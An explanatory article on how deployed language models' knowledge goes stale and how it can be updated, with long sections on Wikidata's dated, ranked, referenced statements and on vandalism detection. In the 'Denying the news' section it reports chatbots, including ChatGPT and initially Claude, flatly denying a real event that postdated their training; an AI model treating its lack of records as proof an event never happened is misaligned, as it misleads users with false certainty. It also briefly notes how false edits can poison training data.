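# Keeping a deployed language model's knowledge of the world current: retrieval, weight editing and retraining

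## How a deployed model's knowledge goes out of date

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its facts from its training text, which ends at some date. After that date, presidents leave office, companies replace their products and journals withdraw papers, so some of what the model learned goes out of date. The model's operator has to update its answers, and users need a way to tell whether that has happened.

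### Weights, context and cutoff

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that, at each position, it gives a higher probability to the token that follows. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the model's output. The model learns facts through these adjustments, not from separate entries like those in a database. If many documents name the same person as president of a country, the weights come to encode the name somehow, because that helps the model predict those documents.

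Developers say little about exactly which text they use. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets and other material, including text generated by other models. The company removes duplicates and filters the data. After pretraining, post-training turns the model from a text predictor into an assistant.

Once a model is deployed, its weights stay fixed, even as people talk to it. The context, which consists of the user's question and any instructions and documents the operator adds, changes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's larger models accept up to one million tokens of context, or roughly 555,000 words by the conversion in Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5.1*. But a fact supplied in the context is gone when the next conversation starts.

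A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without being given a document. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In an instruction quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic told Claude that it had suspended access to two Claude models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and had restored it on July 1. Anthropic added that these events fall after the training data ends, so Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Without the notice, Claude would have to look up the suspension to confirm it.

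### Three routes to newer knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. When a question arrives, the system searches a collection of documents, or the web, and places what it finds in the context before the model answers. The simplest related method is Anthropic's notice, a document that someone chose in advance and attached to every conversation.

Weight editing updates particular facts. The maintainer picks a stored answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and makes a targeted change to the weights, or to a small memory attached to them, so that the model gives the new answer without needing a document. The maintainer hopes everything else stays the same.

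The remaining option is more training. Continued pretraining trains the existing model on newer text with the same next-word objective, while full retraining trains a new model from scratch on a newer collection. Training an existing model on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of knowledge or skills it had before.

### What kind of change is it?

"Updating a fact" covers several different jobs.

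Some facts are new. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) covered the capture the same day. No model trained on older text could contain this fact, so the maintainer has to add it, along with whatever follows from it, which is harder.

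A replaced fact is one that was true and later stopped being true. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.1 marks that model as "Latest", with a release date of September 1, 2026, but the company's *Models overview* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 in its place. The older claim was correct in September, so the right repair is to give it an end date, as curated knowledge bases do, rather than treat it as an error. The export-control suspension lasted under three weeks, but a model whose training text ended in late June could describe it as current for as long as the model is deployed.

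A correction concerns something that was never true. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found that pictures and videos of the arrest that many people shared were AI-generated or manipulated. The claim "this photograph shows the arrest" was false from the start, so giving it an end date would be the wrong repair. Training on newer text does not reliably prevent such errors either, because the fakes appeared on the web in the same weeks as reports of the real event.

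A retraction changes the standing of a source. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues had suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. It is still true that the paper was published and suggested the link. But a maintainer has to find every answer that relied on it, which is possible only if someone recorded where the answers came from.

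Some questions have no settled answer, such as whether Kosovo is a state. It declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and many governments recognise it, but Serbia, Russia and China do not. Writing either position into a model as fact would be a mistake, so developers should instead update the model's knowledge of who holds which view.

### The dates that developers publish

The leading developers' newest published knowledge cutoffs fall between March and June 2026. Anthropic gives June 2026 for all four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for the model of that name, a model from September 2026. Google gives March 2026 for its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the model's official description, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, says users may find that its knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains.

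For Google's larger Gemini 4 models there seems to be no date at all. Temso (2026), a marketing-software company that keeps a running list of cutoffs, found none for Gemini 4 Argon or Gemini 4 Carbon as of November. (The list is itself a small lesson in the subject. It carries a November 2026 date and describes Gemini 4 Carbon as open only to selected cyber defenders, although Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced its release to developers and consumers on November 10.)

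| Model | Developer | Stated knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | April 30, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | None found as of November 2026 |

The newest models start out only a few months behind the present, but models in service are often much older. According to Temso, many companies' software still runs on GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. By November 2026, it was 37 months behind.

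### Why one date misleads

Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", after which the model may still know some things, but less fully and less dependably. The two dates fall in the same month for its newest models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and, according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, training data that runs to July 2025. Someone who read only the later date would expect the model to know five months of events that it may know poorly.

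A model tends to learn an event better when more of its training text covers it, so it should know less about events just before its training cutoff than about older ones. An event from the last month before the cutoff has only a few weeks of news reports, while one from five years earlier also has encyclopedia articles, retrospectives, court records and books, along with many copies of each.

Copies turn out to matter a good deal. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out how to estimate a model's effective cutoff for a given source, meaning the date of the version of that source which the model fits best. Their measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

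$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data gets a low score.

The researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest for each month. They treat the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The minimum is not always sharp, so they advise reading it as a range of dates.

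Models trained on the Pile, an open collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best matched Wikipedia as it stood that month, as expected. The model trained on RedPajama best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from 2023. Because the data was public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason, and they found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023.

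Old versions of Wikipedia articles also entered the training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much training text. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many pages that are years old, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Deduplication should have removed the repeated copies, but the software missed versions that differed only slightly and even some exact copies. As a result, the old versions appeared several times and the current one typically once. The Pile, a training dataset, avoided this problem because its makers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without that repetition, had an earlier effective cutoff.

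These models are now old, and the finding is best read as describing a mechanism. It is hard to tell from outside whether the same thing happens in current commercial models. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, said in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that makes the open Olmo models, that the team had also run the method on some closed models but could not verify the results. Google's caveat about Gemini 3.8 Flash does at least show that a model in 2026 can still have more recent knowledge in some fields than in others. The earlier of the caveat's two dates, January 2025, is in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google does not explain why there are two dates, but this suggests that newer text reached only some fields.

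*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) reports that models often give the wrong cutoff date when asked, and that the maintainers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, have publicly called such answers unreliable. A better check is to turn search off, ask the model several questions about each month's developments in one's own field, and see from which month correct answers become less frequent. Asking about a single famous event is not enough, because a model can answer correctly about an election and still be a year out of date on tax law. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can also repeat the perplexity test, which gave stable results with as few as 100 documents.

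### What happens to accuracy

If a model's knowledge thins out gradually, its accuracy should slope downward rather than drop sharply at the cutoff. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found roughly this pattern in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from each day's news. For every day from January 2020 to December 2024, they selected six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR and had a language model write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the events in them. A question might ask where the second known US case of bird flu in a human would be found by March 2024. Another automated step removed questions that were ambiguous, too obvious, or answerable before the article appeared, leaving 31,510 questions.

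Over those five years, the models' performance without outside documents dropped by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was smoother than the researchers had expected, and it became steeper around the models' cutoffs. Supplying recent news articles raised accuracy, but it still declined over time.

Every question is phrased as a forecast. A model may have read the outcomes of events before its cutoff in training, but it has to predict later ones, so the drop reflects both missing knowledge and the difficulty of prediction. For the same reason, the result with added articles is weak evidence about whether retrieval can supply a fact that has already been published. The researchers also switched to newer question-writing models in October 2024, which could have changed the difficulty of the last three months' questions. None of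 this would easily produce a steady five-year decline, though the exact percentages are specific to the models and questions of that period.

### Denying the news

Confidently denying a real event is a worse failure than making a wrong forecast. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a test that *Wired* ran shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern on the day of Maduro's capture. *Wired* asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and insisted that Maduro was still free.

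According to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude at first gave a similar answer, that the invasion had not happened as of its cutoff in January 2025. It then ran a web search, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. The search made the difference, because Claude's weights were no more useful than ChatGPT's.

Both first replies presented the model's lack of any record of an event as evidence that the event had not happened. A cutoff justifies saying only "my information ends before then." Newer models do not by themselves solve the problem. The model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026 has a December 2025 cutoff, according to Temso's list, which is shortly before the raid.

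*Wired* called the denials expected behaviour, given the cutoffs (September 2024 in ChatGPT's case). The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. It argued that if the cutoff were the limit, ChatGPT would have given outdated answers every time, but when the group asked it the same question, its answers were not always outdated. The objection seems right, because ChatGPT could search the web. The cutoff explains why its weights lacked information about the event, but not why the system answered without searching.

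## Recording facts with dates, sources and ranks

A curated knowledge base has a field where a maintainer can note that Keir Starmer was Britain's prime minister "until July 2026", while a language model's weights do not. The largest open one is Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit. Its volunteers have spent fourteen years working out how to change a fact without losing the old version.

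Wikidata is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Wikipedia uses it to fill the information boxes beside its articles, and Siri and Alexa have used it to answer questions. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities, nearly all of them items, which are the people, places, genes, books and other things that its facts describe. In early 2025 it had about 1.65 billion statements, or roughly 14 per item. Saved edits are numbered consecutively, and by October 2026 the numbers had passed 2.55 billion, an average of about half a million edits a day since the launch in October 2012. Many of these edits were made by bots, programs that import data in bulk from other databases.

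### The parts of a statement

Wikidata gives every item a number beginning with Q and every property (a type of attribute or relation) a number beginning with P. Names alone would be ambiguous. For example, two items are called "Elvis Presley", one for the singer (Q303) and one for the album (Q610926).

A statement joins an item to a value through a property. The value can be another item, a date, a quantity or a piece of text. According to Wikidata's glossary, an editor can also enter "no value" or "unknown value". For example, "no value" can record that an office is vacant, which is different from nobody having entered a value.

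Qualifiers limit a statement. The "start time" and "end time" qualifiers mark the period in which it was true. The "point in time" qualifier suits measurements that describe one moment and soon change, such as a population or a school's number of students.

References record where the claim came from. "Stated in" names the source, usually by pointing to another Wikidata item, such as a newspaper or a database. "Reference URL" gives the address of a page, and "retrieved" gives the day the editor looked at it. The retrieval date matters because pages change. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026) went online at 11:58 UTC on the day Starmer left office, and the station had revised it by 13:13.

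Wikidata's software stores each reference as a separate record, so many statements can share one. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) found an average of about 11 statements per reference. One reference, to a paper from an astronomical catalogue service, supports more than 1.5 million statements. If a source is retracted, as the Wakefield paper was, a maintainer can therefore list every statement that cites it.

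Each statement also has a rank, which records the editors' collective judgement of the claim rather than its source. The default rank is normal. Editors mark the most current value, or the one that best represents consensus, as preferred, and mark a value they know to be wrong as deprecated. Under the rules in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors may not use ranks to push their own side of a dispute.

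### From Starmer to Burnham

Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, reports that Burnham became prime minister on Monday, July 20, 2026, when King Charles III asked him to form a government. Starmer had announced his resignation in June, and Burnham had become Labour leader on Friday, July 17. An editor recording when Burnham took office as prime minister has to pick the Monday from the several dates in the news reports.

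The office belongs on the item for the United Kingdom (Q145), under the property "head of government" (P6). If editors follow Wikidata's rules, the latest entries look like this on the eve of the handover:

| Value | Start time | End time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | October 25, 2022 | July 5, 2024 | normal |
| Keir Starmer | July 5, 2024 | (none) | preferred |

After it, they look like this:

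| Value | Start time | End time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | October 25, 2022 | July 5, 2024 | normal |
| Keir Starmer | July 5, 2024 | July 20, 2026 | normal |
| Andy Burnham | July 20, 2026 | (none) | preferred |

The editor has added one statement, put an end date on another and changed its rank. Starmer's statement is still there, with its references. Burnham's, written out in full, might be:

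```
United Kingdom (Q145)
  head of government (P6): Andy Burnham
    rank: preferred
    start time (P580): 20 July 2026
    reference
      stated in (P248): Associated Press
      reference URL (P854): address of the news report
      retrieved (P813): 20 July 2026
```

What a query returns depends on how it treats ranks. The Wikidata Query Service stores statements in two forms. The full form covers every statement, with its rank, qualifiers and references. The simple form is a bare subject-property-value triple, and it exists only for statements of the "best" rank. Those are the preferred statements for that item and property if there are any, and otherwise the normal ones. A default query, in the query language SPARQL, uses the simple form:

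```
SELECT ?pm { wd:Q145 wdt:P6 ?pm }
```

Before the edit, this returns Starmer. Afterwards it returns Burnham. A question about an earlier date needs the full form, because only the full form has the dates. This query finds the prime minister on March 1, 2026:

```
SELECT ?pm {
  wd:Q145 p:P6 ?st .
  ?st ps:P6 ?pm ; pq:P580 ?start ; wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?st pq:P582 ?end }
  FILTER (?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
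  FILTER (?start <= "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER (!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
}
```

The query selects every statement that had started by that day and had not yet ended, except deprecated ones. It returns Starmer whether someone runs it before or after the handover.

An incomplete edit can make the default query return the wrong values. If an editor adds Burnham at normal rank and leaves Starmer at preferred, the query still returns Starmer. If both are preferred, it returns both. If no value is preferred, it returns every prime minister on the list. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a request on the task tracker that Wikidata's developers use, one editor describes a complete update for Washington, D.C., which involved adding the new mayor, marking her as preferred and setting the old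 mayor back to normal. Anyone who supplies a model with results from default queries should check that the preferred value has no end date.

### Ended or wrong

Under Wikidata's rules, a statement that is out of date but was accurate for its period, such as Starmer's, stays in Wikidata and gets an end date. Only claims that contain an error should be marked as deprecated, including claims that people once believed but were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos.

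Editors can attach a reason to a deprecation. The standard reasons include "person found to be alive", for dates of death, and others for withdrawn awards, invalidated election results and entries that mix up two different things.

According to Wikidata's help page, keeping a wrong claim lets the next editor see that it is wrong and avoid adding it again. Keeping it also preserves the history of an idea and suits a database meant to record what sources claim. Editors often delete such claims anyway. One contributor to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator blamed the interface, saying that many users could barely tell that a claim was deprecated.

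A bare triple such as *(United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer)* has no room for a date, source or rank, so whether it is true depends on when someone reads it. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes how Wikidata stores the source, qualifiers and rank in a full statement, and how the software can also assert a chosen claim as a plain triple. The plain triple is convenient but leaves out the claim's history.

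Suppose someone compares two lists of plain triples, one from June 2026 and one from August, and finds two triples missing from the second list. One is the Starmer triple, which stopped being true. The other gave a date of death for a person who turned out to be alive, so it was never true. The lists don't show this difference, so researchers who build tests of model updating from pairs of Wikidata snapshots have to recover it from the full statements.

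Triples can also merge separate facts. The actor George C. Scott was married to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 to 1965 and again from 1967 to 1972. Qualifiers keep the two marriages distinct, but as triples both become *(George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)*, which a set of triples can contain only once. The triple also doesn't show that either marriage ended.

### When it was true and when someone recorded it

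Wikidata's start and end times show when a fact was true, but not when editors recorded it. Database designers call the first valid time and the second transaction time, and a maintainer needs both.

Suppose nobody had entered the handover in Wikidata until July 22. A query on July 21 would have returned Starmer, and a model trained on that day's snapshot would have learned the same. After the edit, a query about who was prime minister on July 21 would correctly return Burnham, but Starmer would still be the right answer to a question about what Wikidata contained that day.

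Wikidata's revision history shows when each fact was recorded. According to Wiki Education's *Checking an item's history*, it lists every edit made to an item, with the date, the editor, the size of the change and a short summary. The query service holds only the current version of each statement, so to find out what it would have returned last spring, a reader has to check the item's history or find a snapshot from that time.

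The date a correction reached Wikidata helps a model's maintainer trace an error. If the correction came before the training snapshot and the model still gives the old answer, something went wrong in training. If it came later, the model correctly learned what was then an outdated statement. A statement's edit history can also be evidence of its quality. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) uses it as one of three indicators of problematic statements, on the assumption that how the community treats a statement over time shows whether it finds the statement acceptable.

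### Do the references support the statements?

Most statements have a reference. Amaral and colleagues counted about 196 million statements in a random fifth of the items in a snapshot from April 16, 2020, and 77% had at least one reference. Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill put the share at more than 73% in *RQSS*, which describes a system for scoring references. A missing reference is not always a fault, because the rules exempt common knowledge and a few other types of claim.

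A statement can have a reference and still be poorly sourced, however. *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, by Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues, was the first study to examine what the references contained. The researchers took Wikidata's edit history up to October 2016 and looked only at external references, those with a web address, which were then 6% of the total. Nearly nine tenths of the relevant ones pointed to two biology sites, and a single bot had added almost all of those, so they excluded them. They then sampled 2,586 of the remaining references with English-language sources.

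Paid online workers checked whether the cited page mentioned the statement's subject, property and value, and identified the page's type of author and publisher. Five workers answered each question. The researchers checked some of the links automatically instead. About 61% of the references were both relevant (they supported the statement) and authoritative (they came from a type of source that Wikidata's policy accepts).

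That 61% is often repeated, but it depends heavily on one link. The address of a US census file appeared in 512 of the sampled references (19.8%) and had since begun redirecting to a page without the data. Without those references, the figure would be about 76%. The link may also explain much of the gap between references added by people, 78% of which were good, and those added by bots, 41% of which were good. The census references were probably sound when the bot added them, but when a bot cites one page for thousands of statements, all of those references go bad if the page moves.

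Amaral and colleagues covered more types of reference and six languages: English, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. They sampled 385 references in each, 2,310 in all. A script checked those that led to structured data, and online workers judged most of the others. This time 91.7% were relevant and 67% authoritative. More than 90% of references were authoritative in English and in Dutch, but only 52% were in Japanese, where many led to Wikipedia, which does not count as authoritative.

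The later figure of 92% measures only relevance, and its sample contained only working links, so the two studies do not show an improvement from 61% to 92%. In a separate check, 87% of the addresses worked. If a dead link counts as a failure, just under 80% of references support their statements. The sample also gives the six languages equal weight, though English dominates in Wikidata.

References with a direct web address were relevant 90% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only named a source, with no address or catalogue number. The source may well contain the fact, but a reader sent to the front page of a database cannot find it. A team that keeps its own record of model updates can avoid this problem by storing the address of the exact page or, better, the passage.

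Checking more than a billion statements by hand is out of the question, so Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, in *ProVe*, built a program to help. It splits the referenced page into passages, turns the triple into a sentence, picks the five most relevant passages and uses a language model to estimate whether each one supports the sentence, refutes it or does neither. It then has to combine the estimates. One of three methods that the researchers propose is a weighted sum,

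$$\mu_k = \sum_i \max(\rho_i, 0)\,\sigma_i^k,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the relevance of passage $i$ and $\sigma_i^k$ is the estimated probability that the passage belongs to class $k$ (supports, refutes or neither). The class with the highest total wins. A very relevant passage therefore counts for more, and one with a negative relevance score counts for nothing.

The researchers tested ProVe on 416 pairs of statement and reference from March 2022, spread evenly over different websites. It was right about whether the page supported the statement in 79.4% of cases, and in 87.5% where the page stated the fact in ordinary sentences. Online workers judged that 73.6% of the sets of selected passages supported the statement. If the labels for whole pages were split in a similar way, a program that always answered "supported" would have been right almost as often as ProVe was overall. ProVe's macro-averaged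 F1 score, which gives the rarer class as much weight as the common one, was only 57.4% overall, against 82.9% on pages with ordinary sentences. ProVe seems useful for sorting pages with ordinary sentences into likely good and likely bad references, but a person should still check the doubtful ones.

A newer system, described in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), queries for statements that lack a required reference, such as Václav Havel's receipt of the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. It then searches the web for documents that a language model can check them against. Both systems use language models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Current models would probably judge a passage better, but they would not help when a page has disappeared.

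### Missing dates and uneven coverage

A statement with a start date and no end date can mean that the fact still holds, or that it ended and nobody entered the end date. The query for March 1, 2026 treats both cases as still true. If Sunak's end date were missing, the query would return both Sunak and Starmer. Two answers are at least a warning when an office has one holder, but an extra member on a company's board or an extra record label for a singer would not look wrong.

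Ranks often give little help here. According to the discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, preferred and deprecated statements together rose from about 720,000 in June 2019 to about 15 million in June 2020, which was still only around 1.5% of all statements. Many properties have just one value and need no ranking, but when a property has several values that nobody has ranked, a default query returns both old and new ones.

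A single event can also require edits to several items, and changing one does not automatically update the rest. Burnham's appointment affects the items for the United Kingdom, Burnham, Starmer and the office. The change of party leader affects others, and Burnham had been mayor of Greater Manchester until shortly before, so that statement needs an end date too. The software can check for some inconsistencies, such as a country with two capitals, but it only flags them as possible errors and does not block the edit.

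The studies of references did not measure how long a typical update takes. Färber and colleagues had earlier compared five large knowledge bases and rated Wikidata well for timeliness, which is encouraging, but only shows how it did relative to the other four. A change of prime minister attracts editors at once, whereas the Washington editor described the mayor they were adding as "new(ish)".

Coverage depends on what contributors are interested in. In the 2020 data, one biology site accounted for 38% of the web addresses in references, and astronomical objects made up 7.6% of all items. In May 2025, Wikidata's operators split the query service in two to cope with its growth. Scholarly articles now have their own service, so a search for retracted papers on the main one will miss them.

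Wikidata is therefore a good source of updates about heads of government, but a doubtful one about the head of a small charity. For the charity, a missing end date is weak evidence that the person still holds the post until someone checks when an editor last changed the statement and whether the reference still leads to a page that names the person.

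## Keeping false edits out of the sources

Anyone can edit Wikidata, including vandals. In 2017 someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem there to the hit song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer when asked about the anthem. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* as a reason to build better vandalism detectors. Once an editor had corrected the entry, iPhones could give the right answer again, but a language model trained on a copy containing the false edit could have kept the wrong answer until its next update.

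### From edit filter to block

The first check on a new edit is a set of edit filters, rules that run when someone presses save. A filter can refuse the edit, warn the editor, or let it through with a tag so that others review it. Filters work best on crude patterns, such as a new account emptying a page.

Wikidata uses rules called property constraints to warn about inconsistencies, such as a country with two capitals. These rules test a value's form more than its truth, so a rule that an anthem must be a piece of music would not flag an edit that falsely listed "Despacito" as a country's anthem.

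Next, a scoring model estimates how likely editors are to revert the edit (restore the page to an earlier state). Volunteers known as patrollers use the scores to decide what to check first. Patrollers don't get to every edit, and Wikimedia Phabricator describes a "long tail" of Wikipedias with very few active administrators or patrollers. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) found that the number of administrators was stable or growing on most Wikipedias but falling on most of the larger ones, which hold much of the content that others copy.

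A patroller who finds vandalism reverts it. Any editor can undo an edit, but Wikidata reserves a quicker tool, rollback, for trusted users. If the vandalism continues, administrators can protect the page, which limits editing to certain groups of users, or block the account responsible. Both measures can also shut out honest editors, so administrators tend to use them last.

### How a model scores an edit

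The Wikidata model by Trokhymovych and colleagues first compares the item before and after the edit and lists everything the editor added, removed or changed. It replaces the Q and P numbers with English labels, so the Bulgarian edit becomes a short line of text about Bulgaria, its anthem and two songs. A small multilingual language model estimates the chance of a revert from each line. If the edit contains several changes, the program averages the estimates. A second model, made of decision trees, combines that average with details such as the age of the editor's account and the time since the item's last revision to produce a score between 0 and 1.

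The researchers used past reverts as training labels instead of labelling millions of edits by hand. They collected 4.8 million edits that people had made through Wikidata's ordinary interface between September 2021 and September 2023, keeping all the reverted ones and a sample of the rest. A revert is a noisy sign of vandalism, because people undo their own slips and because many of the edits reverted in edit wars, where two sides keep reverting each other, are honest repairs. Filtering out self-reverts and edit-war reverts removed 57.7% of the edits initially marked as reverted.

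The model therefore learns which edits editors tend to revert, and a plausible lie that went unnoticed was labelled a good edit in the training data. An experienced editor also judged 1,000 edits and reached a clear verdict on 755. On these, the model's AUC (the chance that it scores a random bad edit above a random good one) was 0.932, close to the 0.924 measured using reverts as the labels. This is only a partial check, because even an experienced editor can miss a well-made falsehood.

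An older dataset gives some idea of how much vandalism reverts can miss. In *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017) describe the Wikidata Vandalism Corpus, which covers 82 million human edits from October 2012 to June 2016. They labelled an edit as vandalism if someone had used rollback on it, which gave 198,147 cases, or about 0.24%. In a manual check, 86% of those labels were right. They also estimated that about 1% of all edits were unlabelled vandalism, which is some 800,000 edits, or about four for every labelled one.

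The corpus supplied the data for the WSDM Cup 2017, a competition in which five teams submitted software to score edits as they arrived. The best entry reached an AUC of 0.947. The newer model's lower score isn't directly comparable, because it was tested on different edits with differently chosen labels. On its own test data, the newer model clearly beat ORES, the scoring service Wikidata was using. To find 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to review 29% of edits with the newer model and 55% with ORES.

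As described in 2025, however, the model did not process changes to qualifiers or ranks, so a maintainer who relies on end dates needs another way to check them.

### Why most alarms are false

Vandalism is rare on Wikidata, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 100,000 edits (0.2%) are vandalism, and a model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of good edits. It flags 180 bad edits and 4,990 good ones. A patroller who checks all 5,170 flagged edits will find about one case of vandalism for every 29 checked.

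In general, if a share $p$ of edits is vandalism, and the model flags a share $r$ of the bad edits and a share $f$ of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

In this example, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18% for half the alarms to be real. The share of real alarms also depends on how common vandalism is. If the true rate is 1.2%, as Heindorf and colleagues' estimate of missed cases implies, and the model catches those cases as well as the others, about one alarm in six is real.

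AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare vandalism is. The winner of the WSDM Cup had an AUC of 0.947 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.458. The second measure is roughly the share of alarms that were real, averaged across thresholds.

The same thing happens on real wikis. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, engineers set a separate threshold for each Wikipedia on a list, so that the model would flag about 15% of the edits from August 2024 to September 2025 that editors had left in place.

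| Wikipedia | Share of edits reverted | Reverted edits flagged | Reverted edits missed | Other edits flagged | Share of flagged edits that editors reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.0% | 108,265 | 26,904 | 486,875 | 18% |
| Japanese | 2.7% | 30,792 | 24,482 | 302,514 | 9% |
| Urdu | 0.2% | 1,219 | 307 | 125,039 | 1% |

The model caught about 80% of reverted edits on both the German and Urdu Wikipedias, but an Urdu patroller would have to read about 100 flagged edits to find one that editors had reverted. Some of the other 99 may be bad edits that nobody noticed, especially if few people were checking edits.

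Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged edit. If a person will check it, a false alarm takes up a minute of their time, and *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) accepts low precision in return for catching more vandalism. If software will revert the edit automatically, a false alarm removes someone's honest work, which can drive newcomers away. People who edit without an account are affected more. The new Wikidata model flags their edits 4.4 times as often as those of registered users, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. Part of that gap is justified, because more of their edits are vandalism. A version that didn't use information about the editor had a ratio of 2.1, but it was less accurate.

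Automoderator, a Wikimedia Foundation tool that reverts edits automatically, uses high thresholds for this reason. Each community sets its own, and the Foundation's Chris Albon recalls a figure of about 0.985 for Turkish Wikipedia. A threshold that works on one wiki may fail on another. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, staff tested a threshold of 0.87 on 4,508 edits to Simple English Wikipedia from late January 2026. They had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that this threshold would be wrong about 1% of the time. Automoderator would have reverted roughly 500 of the edits, about as many as the 509 that everyone on the wiki had reverted. Staff did not expect the tool to find every bad edit, so they concluded that the threshold was probably too low there. A model maintainer who filters edits by score should likewise set the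 threshold using a sample from the same wiki.

### Using the scores outside Wikimedia

Maintainers can get these scores for Wikidata. The Foundation began hosting the new model in November 2025 at the request of Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. A public stream of scores followed in July 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change* puts the load at about five edits a second, with peaks of around twelve. Before the launch, half the requests took no more than 0.4 seconds. After the launch, Enterprise's requests slowed, and engineers added capacity in August.

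A missing score doesn't mean an edit is safe. The plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata [1 week]* was for Enterprise's feed to send an item on even if the request for a score failed. Scores can also change. When engineers replaced a fixed list of item labels with current ones from Wikidata, one test edit's score rose from 0.05 to 0.44. A maintainer should therefore save each score with its date and the scoring model's version. The scoring model also goes out of date, and its developers recommend retraining it monthly.

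### How long false edits last

Wikipedia editors repair most of the obvious damage within hours. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found that when another editor reverted a newcomer's edit within 48 hours, the median time to reversion was 105 minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that about 35% of reversions on English Wikipedia took more than 30 minutes.

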